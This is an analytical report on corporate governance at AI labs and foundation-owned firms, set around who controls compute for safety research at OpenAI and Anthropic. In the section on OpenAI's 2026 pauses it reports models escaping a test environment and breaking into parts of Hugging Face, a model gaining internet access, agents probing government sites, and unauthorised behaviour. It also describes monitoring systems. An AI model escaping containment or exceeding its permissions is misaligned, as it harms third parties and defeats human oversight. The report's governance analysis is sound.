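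Sørensen complained that the board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the market for obesity drugs, according to BioPharma Dive. He called the need for such large job cuts a "huge failure" and said that both managers and directors should ask what they could have done differently. But the foundation did not propose a different budget. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it fully supported Doustdar's appointment and the September plans. It wanted Sørensen to chair the company for two or three years, help the new managers carry out those plans, and find a long-term successor.

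Shareholders elected Sørensen, along with a new vice chair and two other directors, on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, kept his seat, as did four directors elected by employees. A fifth candidate, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn before the meeting. The foundation did not name a replacement and left the incoming board to find two more candidates, according to another Novo Nordisk announcement (2025). The company later nominated three people to join in March 2026, including one the foundation had already chosen (Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk nominates 2 industry vets to board in latest leadership shake-up*).

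The foundation could replace the company's leadership within weeks, without waiting for the next annual meeting or persuading other investors, whereas Rockefeller had to campaign for votes to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. However, Sørensen now chaired both the foundation and the company. He knew the business unusually well, which could help him question its executives. But if the company's new strategy fails, the foundation will have to judge a board led by its own chair. Hansmann and Thomsen's research on distance gives some reason to worry about this closeness.

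### What happened to the spending

Novo Nordisk's spending changed around this time, but it is hard to credit the new board because the company had announced the job cuts two months before the election. It had also already recorded most of their cost, according to its *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 30 September* (2025), which put restructuring costs at around 9 billion Danish kroner. The later annual figure was around 8 billion kroner.

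| | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on factories and equipment | DKK 47.2 billion | DKK 60.1 billion | About DKK 55 billion |
| Spending on intangible assets, such as rights to new drugs | DKK 4.1 billion | DKK 30.0 billion | Not stated |

Research and development costs rose by 8% in 2025, to DKK 52.0 billion, but the new directors were in office for only the last six weeks of that year. Spending on intangible assets also rose sharply, mainly because the company bought Akero Therapeutics, a deal it had announced in October, before the old board left. The new board continued the reorganisation it had inherited, and for 2026 Novo Nordisk planned to put some of the savings into research and marketing, mainly for obesity and diabetes.

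Spending on factories and equipment was the clearest change after the election. It fell 16% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to DKK 11.3 billion, according to the company's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2026 to 31 March* (2026). The new directors may have asked for this reduction, but the old directors would probably have approved one too, because the company had just finished a year of exceptionally heavy building and expected adjusted sales to fall by 5% to 13% in 2026. By November 2026 the sales outlook had improved to between a 2% fall and 2% growth (Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026)), which makes it even harder to separate the board's influence from the market's.

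The foundation may have influenced spending before it changed the directors. It had supported replacing the chief executive and had asked to be closer to the board's discussions months before the September plan. Doustdar had good reason to consider what an owner with 77% of the votes would accept. If he did, the foundation influenced him through his expectations, just as British boards influenced executives who dropped proposals they expected directors to reject. The public record doesn't show whether this happened, because it contains the final plan but not the alternatives executives considered.

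### Whether foundations divide the budget

The Danish statistics are a broader but cruder test. Thomsen and colleagues scored companies on an index of long-term behaviour, combining nine accounting measures of investment, employment and financing, including research spending and sales growth. They note that managers largely handle these matters, while owners or boards largely handle ownership, senior appointments and the overall level of debt.

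On an index from 0 to 1, foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and other companies averaged 0.46. After adjustment, the difference was 0.012, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The adjusted difference in owners' capital was about a third of a standard deviation. Foundation ownership was therefore more strongly associated with a decision that owners and boards usually make than with the decisions they usually leave to managers. The small difference on the index came mostly from financing, and there was no clear difference in the employee measures.

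Many unlisted companies did not report research spending, which pushed their investment scores towards zero and could have hidden a real difference. The index also uses company-wide totals, so, like studies of total R&D, it would miss a shift of money between research programmes. The statistics are therefore weak evidence that foundations never influence how resources are divided, but they give no sign that foundations routinely decide this.

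There is moderately good evidence that foundation-owned companies have a longer horizon, and it is strongest for how they finance themselves. A foundation can certainly change a company's directors, and at Novo Nordisk this happened quickly. There is little evidence that foundations take over the budgets of the companies they own. Novo's foundation chose people and endorsed a plan that executives had already announced. This fits the prediction that mission control affects appointments more than how resources are divided, although the foundation's complaint was about slow growth, which is much easier to measure than progress towards a public purpose.

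Foundations directly control their own money. Hansmann and Thomsen quote the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which controls a Danish company of the same name. Once the foundation has secured the company's future, it must use its profits to support causes such as science and the arts, mostly as its board decides. The board can therefore fund a research programme that the company's executives would reject. The OpenAI Foundation could likewise pay for safety research outside the company it controls. The foundation's directors would decide how to divide that money, but the company's executives could still move six units of compute from their own safety team to a product.

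## What the AI labs' governing documents assign to boards

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about who chooses their directors, less about who can stop the release of an AI model, and very little about who divides compute and staff. Any rule about dividing compute and staff would have to assign someone at least one of Fama and Jensen's four steps: proposing a division, approving it, carrying it out, or checking it.

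### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares after the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because it affected a charity's assets. California agreed not to object on the basis of promises recorded in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

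Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, points out that this power is not exclusive. If someone else removed a director, the Foundation would still choose the successor. These rights come with a special class of stock that only the Foundation's board can decide to give up, so they do not depend on the size of its 26% stake.

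The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more of the Foundation's special stock, create other stock that can vote for directors, or amend its charter or bylaws in a way that would harm the Foundation's rights in particular. The list does not include the annual budget, although Ken Moelis's approval rights at his investment bank did cover that bank's budget. If the Foundation disliked the company's budget, it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

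On "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, and it could affect how compute is allocated, depending on what counts as a safety issue. Suppose the invented lab's directors had to vote on moving six units from safety research to product. If that is a safety issue, they may not approve it to please investors, though they could still argue that the extra revenue would pay for more work on the mission. If it is an ordinary business decision, they may also consider investors' returns. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes OpenAI for not explaining publicly how it interprets the phrase. The rule applies to directors' decisions, but in the invented lab the chief executive moved the units without asking the directors.

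The closest the memorandum comes to a rule about resources is a requirement that the company provide, free of charge, the staff, AI models, research access and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two cannot agree on what that includes, the Foundation's board decides. The memorandum does not mention compute, but the Foundation could plausibly ask for it because the list of resources is open-ended.

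If a foundation used this right to get five units from the invented lab for its own safety experiments, the executives could take all five from the lab's safety team. The promise therefore gives the OpenAI Foundation a claim on some resources but no say in how the company divides the rest. OpenAI has not published the detailed agreement, and Not For Private Gain found little public information about what the company has supplied under it.

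### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI put every Foundation director except one on the company's board as well, "to avoid fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also serve on both boards.

The agreements with the two states required a little more separation between the boards. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two directors, including the committee's chair, had to be serving only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend,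 and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He attends meetings of the company's board as a nonvoting observer.

Christiano knows from experience what a safety team can do with more compute, which is the kind of specific knowledge that Fama and Jensen thought boards usually lack. But neither he nor Kolter is a director of the company, which makes them more independent of it but also means they can't vote on its budget. The Foundation directors who can vote on the budget owe duties to the company as well as to the Foundation.

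A reasonable argument for the overlap is that foundation directors who also sit on the company's board see its plans and can vote against them, while a separate board might learn about a budget only after the company had adopted it. But Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish results support keeping some distance between a foundation's directors and its company.

Critics of the two boards have almost opposite worries. Not For Private Gain argues that the directors are too close to the business, noting that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors in 2023, when the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fried does not expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but thinks the arrangement has to work for decades, including with successors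 who are "not as congenial". Both criticisms have some merit because the documents cover in detail who appoints directors but give little guidance on what they should do with the company's resources.

### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the advisory group initiates, the chief executive ratifies and the committee monitors.

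California's memorandum provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes or halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about AI safety. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett called this a "pretty active role" for the committee in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

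Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had held up other models and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee's approval is not a formality, but it is one-sided because it comes from the committee's own chair, and it does not explain what the committee had objected to.

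Halting a release does not determine how the company divides its compute. If such a committee stopped the invented lab's next model, the executives could leave the 40 units with the new-models team, give them to product or move them to safety research. The committee might have more effect on the budget by attaching a condition to the release. It could refuse approval until the lab had completed tests that needed four units, and the executives would then have to find those units somewhere. A committee with no vote on the budget could therefore change it, though only for work connected to a particular model.

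OpenAI's rules have also begun to cover training, which uses a great deal of compute. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for any model in development that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company has no plan to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model to reach that level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

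Anyone who can stop a training run by rejecting its safety documentation has considerable real authority over compute, because stopping the run leaves many computers idle. California's memorandum does not clearly give the committee this power. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure specified is halting a release.

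The campaign Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework before the restructuring and had not updated it by September 2026, so it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. The campaign also considers OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, written for laws in California and the European Union, a weaker substitute. OpenAI (2026) responds to the second objection by calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

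The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the Foundation on overseeing the company. Without such staff, the committee has to rely heavily on the people whose models it reviews. Kolter has a right to the same information as the company's directors, but this helps only as far as those directors are well informed.

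### The Foundation's money and the company's compute

The OpenAI Foundation's board does control one budget, the Foundation's own. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its grants cover life sciences, jobs and the economy, support for communities, and "AI resilience", which means preparing society for AI's risks. By September its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, so the planned spending was about 0.5% of the stake's value. Not For Private Gain compares this with the 5% that an American private foundation would have to spend, or about $10 billion.

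These grants go to outsiders, so they give OpenAI's own safety team no extra compute, though they are large enough to be easily confused with the company's budget. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in the same trial that the nonprofit is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company does the research and ensures safety. Not For Private Gain objects that his account leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. The objection is fair, but Taylor seems right about who runs the research.

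The Foundation's wealth also connects the two budgets, because it consists largely of shares in the company. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company does well. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that, with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

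### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

Anthropic gave a trust, instead of a nonprofit, the power to choose directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees' special Class T stock at first let them elect one of five directors. They would be able to elect a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic says the board selects and oversees the leadership team, which hires and manages the employees. The trustees are therefore two steps away from anyone who drafts a research budget.

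The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain important actions. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives two examples from the charter in force that October: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they elected, but no power to veto the action. Neither example would cover a decision to move compute from one team to another.

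Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a board of seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the trust elects four directors, a right it has held since February, and that shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. One of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

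The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The trustees choose new members by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. KSL explains that this is possible because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, exempt from the usual requirement of an independent committee. An executive may therefore learn of a new trustee before the appointment, though Zinner does not report any right to block it.

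*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the first version of the prospectus explicitly denied the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A decision to give safety research 15% of compute would surely fall under one or the other. Anthropic describes the trust's work as "selecting members of Anthropic's Board of Directors" and advising the board and the company's leaders. Trustees can recommend a larger safety budget, but nobody has to follow their advice.

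### Founders, employees and ordinary shareholders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened the public offering, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who mainly holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
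| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the trust's directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Classes F, T and E carry no right to profits. Class N has the same financial rights as Class A. It differs from the OpenAI Foundation's special stock, also labeled N, which carries the power to appoint directors. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and neither stake came with a general vote. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing capacity, so they may have more influence through contracts than through their shares.

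The single Class F share lets the founders decide who fills the three seats the trust does not control. Anthropic can sell any number of ordinary shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so the people who run Anthropic help choose three of the seven directors who supervise them. The trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if all four seats are full and all four directors agree. In early October 2026, loops reported that one of the trust's seats had been empty since May. A trust that is slow to fill a seat can therefore lose its majority for months. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie. If the three remaining trust directors had opposed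 a plan to cut safety research from 15% of compute to 5%, and the other three directors had supported it, the chief executive could have approved the cut.

It is harder to establish how easily anyone could remove the trust. Under the October charter, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. But loops presumed that the separate trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing published later that month and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

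The employees' votes could therefore matter a great deal in a serious dispute. They might side with the founders, because they report to the executives and own stock or hope to. But many joined because of the mission and know how the company uses its compute, so they might instead defend a trust that tried to protect safety research.

KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F stock no longer exists, the directors will divide into three groups with three-year terms. Shareholders would then need more than one election to replace most of the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that stage. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

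Opinions of this structure depend largely on how much people trust the founders and trustees. Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Popular AI says the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but that it also concentrates authority in a small group. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that it was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen and also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. Mowshowitz thinks the trust resembles "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That would matter more if the trust had to choose directors able to judge a research budget than if it only had to prevent self-dealing.

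### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic says the trust appointed Narasimhan. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

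The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, has been more specific. Under version 2, from October 2024, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and reasons with the board and the trust. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

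That version also made the officer responsible for ensuring that work under the policy received sufficient resources. This is unusually direct for a document of this kind, but it named no amount, so one officer might consider 5 units of compute sufficient and another 15. It also gave the task to somebody inside the company instead of a director or trustee.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The trust can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it receives regular safety briefings. These rights could give the trustees a source of information other than the executives, which the theory suggests is valuable. But the reviews concern the risks of Anthropic's models, so a reviewer might find that the company had tested a model badly without learning that the testing team had lost 40% of its compute.

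### The powers side by side

The table lists each body's powers according to the published documents and reports about them. "None stated" means only that these sources mention no such power.

| Body | Choosing directors | Releasing models | Dividing compute and research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints all the company's directors and can remove them | Acts through its safety committee | Decides what the Foundation itself reasonably needs |
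| Safety and Security Committee | None stated | Can require safeguards or halt a release | None stated |
| OpenAI's company board | None stated | Must consider only the mission on safety issues | General legal power to manage the company |
| OpenAI's executives | None stated | Take the first decision | None stated, but they manage the company day to day |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors | Advises, and can request outside reviews of risk reports | No authority over strategy or daily management |
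| Anthropic's founders | Hold a majority of the vote for the other three | None stated for them as shareholders | None stated for them as shareholders |
| Anthropic's employees as shareholders | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's board | Receives notice of new trustees | Has a safety and risk committee | General legal power to manage the company |
| Anthropic's executives | Some are also founders | Took the first decision under the 2024 policy | None stated, but they manage the company day to day |

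California's memorandum contains no earmark for safety research and no rule on how OpenAI should split its compute. The published accounts of Anthropic's charter and prospectus mention neither. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right or the contract on services for the Foundation. Two agreements involving Anthropic's trust were also private in October 2026. Either company's board could also have reserved some compute through an unpublished resolution.

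The documents and contracts are more informative about the total. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and to use it for "general corporate purposes", including compute and infrastructure. The company had already committed to pay $70.7 billion, about 60% of that sum, in the year from the end of September. Over a much longer period, it had committed to pay roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. A director who joins the board next year will find much of the company's future compute spending already fixed, but these commitments do not determine the split.

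Anthropic's four trust-elected directors could pass an ordinary resolution reserving 15% of compute for safety research, even if the other three directors objected. At OpenAI, a majority of the company's directors could do the same, and the Foundation could replace directors who refused. In both companies, the body responsible for the mission would have to find directors who wanted such a rule.

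## What happened when control and resources were contested at AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their boards' resolutions or a record of who used their compute, so outsiders mostly learn how the labs divide resources when there is a dispute or something goes wrong. Four episodes at these labs, and one at Google, are public in enough detail to ask who proposed a change, who decided on it, what the board knew and what control or resources changed hands. These episodes are weak evidence even together, because there are only five, nearly every witness had a stake in the story, and they became public when someone resigned, sued or wanted credit. Outsiders would not know if a director had quietly persuaded a chief executive to return compute to safety research.

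### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later added that it would do so over the next four years.

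The promise specified a percentage but no definite amount. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a promise, and its total then doubles every year. The table shows what the team would get under three readings of it.

| Year | Lab's total | 20 units every year | 20 units spread over four years | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
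| 2 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 5 | 160 |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 | 20 | 300 |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, but the other two still differ by a factor of four. Under the lowest reading, the team would get just over 1% of the compute the lab used in those years.

About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023 (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said that executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer,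 Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. He was a disappointed team leader and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his account matches what Fortune's sources said.

OpenAI responded that it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to bring safety work closer to its other work. Altman replied to Leike that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told US senators that the company had promised at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and had always meant safety work across the whole company. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement,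 which described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Kwon's version also applies the percentage to a larger base, all computing resources, and counts a much looser category of work. OpenAI may well have met the promise on those terms, but it has not published usage figures that would let anyone check.

When Sutskever made the promise, he was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, so the board had a member who knew exactly what the team needed. He lost that seat in November 2023. There is no public record that the board, before or after that date, voted on the 20%, asked for reports on it or objected when executives refused the team's requests. The directors may have done so in private. But Leike did not publicly cite a board resolution reserving the compute, which would have been a strong argument for him if one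 had existed.

In late May 2024, less than two weeks after news broke that the team had been disbanded, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of its first members but later left. The committee's first task was to review the company's safety processes within 90 days. OpenAI did not reserve any compute in the announcement.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the company's first year under its agreement with California, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, starting with Superalignment. The others were AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Dissolving a team does not prove that its resources were cut, since the same people may continue the same work with the same compute after a reorganisation. But it makes a cut harder to detect, because a director can ask what a named team received last quarter much more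 easily than what "safety across the company" received.

### What the board knew in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

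Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and that directors learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had already been available for months.

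Their answer explains why executives might not have thought the launch worth a board meeting, but it does not contradict Toner. It also shows how hard it was to judge in advance which decisions deserved the directors' attention. ChatGPT became OpenAI's main product, and serving its users takes a great deal of compute that might otherwise have gone to research. Directors who did not know the launch was coming could not ask how it might affect research.

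The board eventually got information from another source, two senior executives who went around the chief executive. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots had come from Murati. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. Such disclosures are much less dependable than a monthly report, because executives make them only when they are unhappy enough to take the risk, and those executives may have their own reasons to want the chief executive gone.

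The board used its power to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and also supplied OpenAI's compute. Authority to approve a budget for researchers does not let directors make them stay. The board was in much the same position as the Israeli board that gave in on the annual budget when its chief executive hinted at resigning, except that at OpenAI almost the whole staff was prepared to leave.

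Musk's lawsuit also brought to light a more traditional agency problem. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras about two months after its October 2025 agreement with California. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this self-dealing, the abuse that worried Berle and Means. A personal stake does not prove that the chips were a bad purchase, and the page does not establish whether directors without a stake approved it. The contract added to OpenAI's total supply of compute, but even a careful board review of it would not have decided which team used the chips.

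### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped training its most advanced models for safety reasons, and this time compute was certainly reallocated. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

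OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. At publication, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure computers. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

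Safety and alignment work moved to the secure computers first. When compute is short, the order of the move determines who gets it, much as Intel's rule about profit margins did. Suppose the invented lab has 15 units of safety research and 40 of new-model training, but its secure computers can take only 20 units in the first month. If safety goes first, it gets all 15 and training gets five. If the lab instead divides the space in proportion to the old budget, safety gets between five and six.

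The new monitoring also uses compute. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to changing it). This figure is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023. If 25 of the invented lab's 40 training units go to monitored inference, monitoring takes about five more. Executives usually decide questions such as whether those five units count as safety research. If they do count, the lab could cut its safety researchers' compute from 15 units to ten and still report 15 units for safety.

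Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety, but neither he nor the company said how much.

OpenAI's post uses "we" throughout and does not attribute the decision to any board, committee or named person. Altman defended it on X, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The most natural reading is that executives made the decision under a rule the company had adopted earlier.

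Some of the authority to stop work has since moved further down, to employees who can idle expensive computers without asking the chief executive or the directors. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

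According to OpenAI, the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, instead places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on government websites. The company's dates are probably better for when the work stopped, and the news story's for when the public found out. The company statement in that story does not mention the board either.

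On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. In Fama and Jensen's terms, researchers seem to have initiated this decision and managers to have ratified it.

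The Safety and Security Committee may have influenced the pauses, either by pressing for them in private or because executives expected it to do so. The two delays it had formally requested earlier became public only because of a lawsuit. Paul Christiano had joined the committee less than two weeks before the September pause. But the August measures mostly concerned training, and the committee's clearest power is over releases.

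The pauses are hard to explain if executives favour growth whenever a board lets them. OpenAI held back training even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was short of compute. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in early September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. Stewardship theory would attribute the decision to hold back training to executives' concern for the mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort legitimate but gave Axios a further reason for it, that more researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, and executives who remembered November 2023 had good reason to take the risk of more departures seriously.

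Toner also welcomed the August pause. She argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. So far, the public evidence is mostly of labs doing so by choice. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both labs have boards chosen for a mission, and each relied on its own staff's view of its safeguards, but they reached different conclusions.

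A board that wanted a larger part in such decisions could start by estimating their cost. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises directors to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including the computing bills that would continue. If the invented lab pays $1 million a month for each of its 40 training units, a 90-day pause would leave $120 million of compute unavailable for its planned use. Directors who had seen that figure beforehand could also decide where the idle units should go, rather than leaving executives to decide in the middle of a crisis.

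### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Mythos, to only about 40 organisations for defensive cybersecurity work (Fortune, 2026). The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. In June Anthropic opened the technology to the public with some safeguards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

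Anthropic's trustees encouraged the limited release, according to a news aggregator's summary of a press article. This evidence is thin because it is second-hand and because "encouraged" could mean anything from changing the executives' minds to agreeing with a plan they had already made. Such encouragement would fit the trustees' role as described by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, which is to advise on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society.

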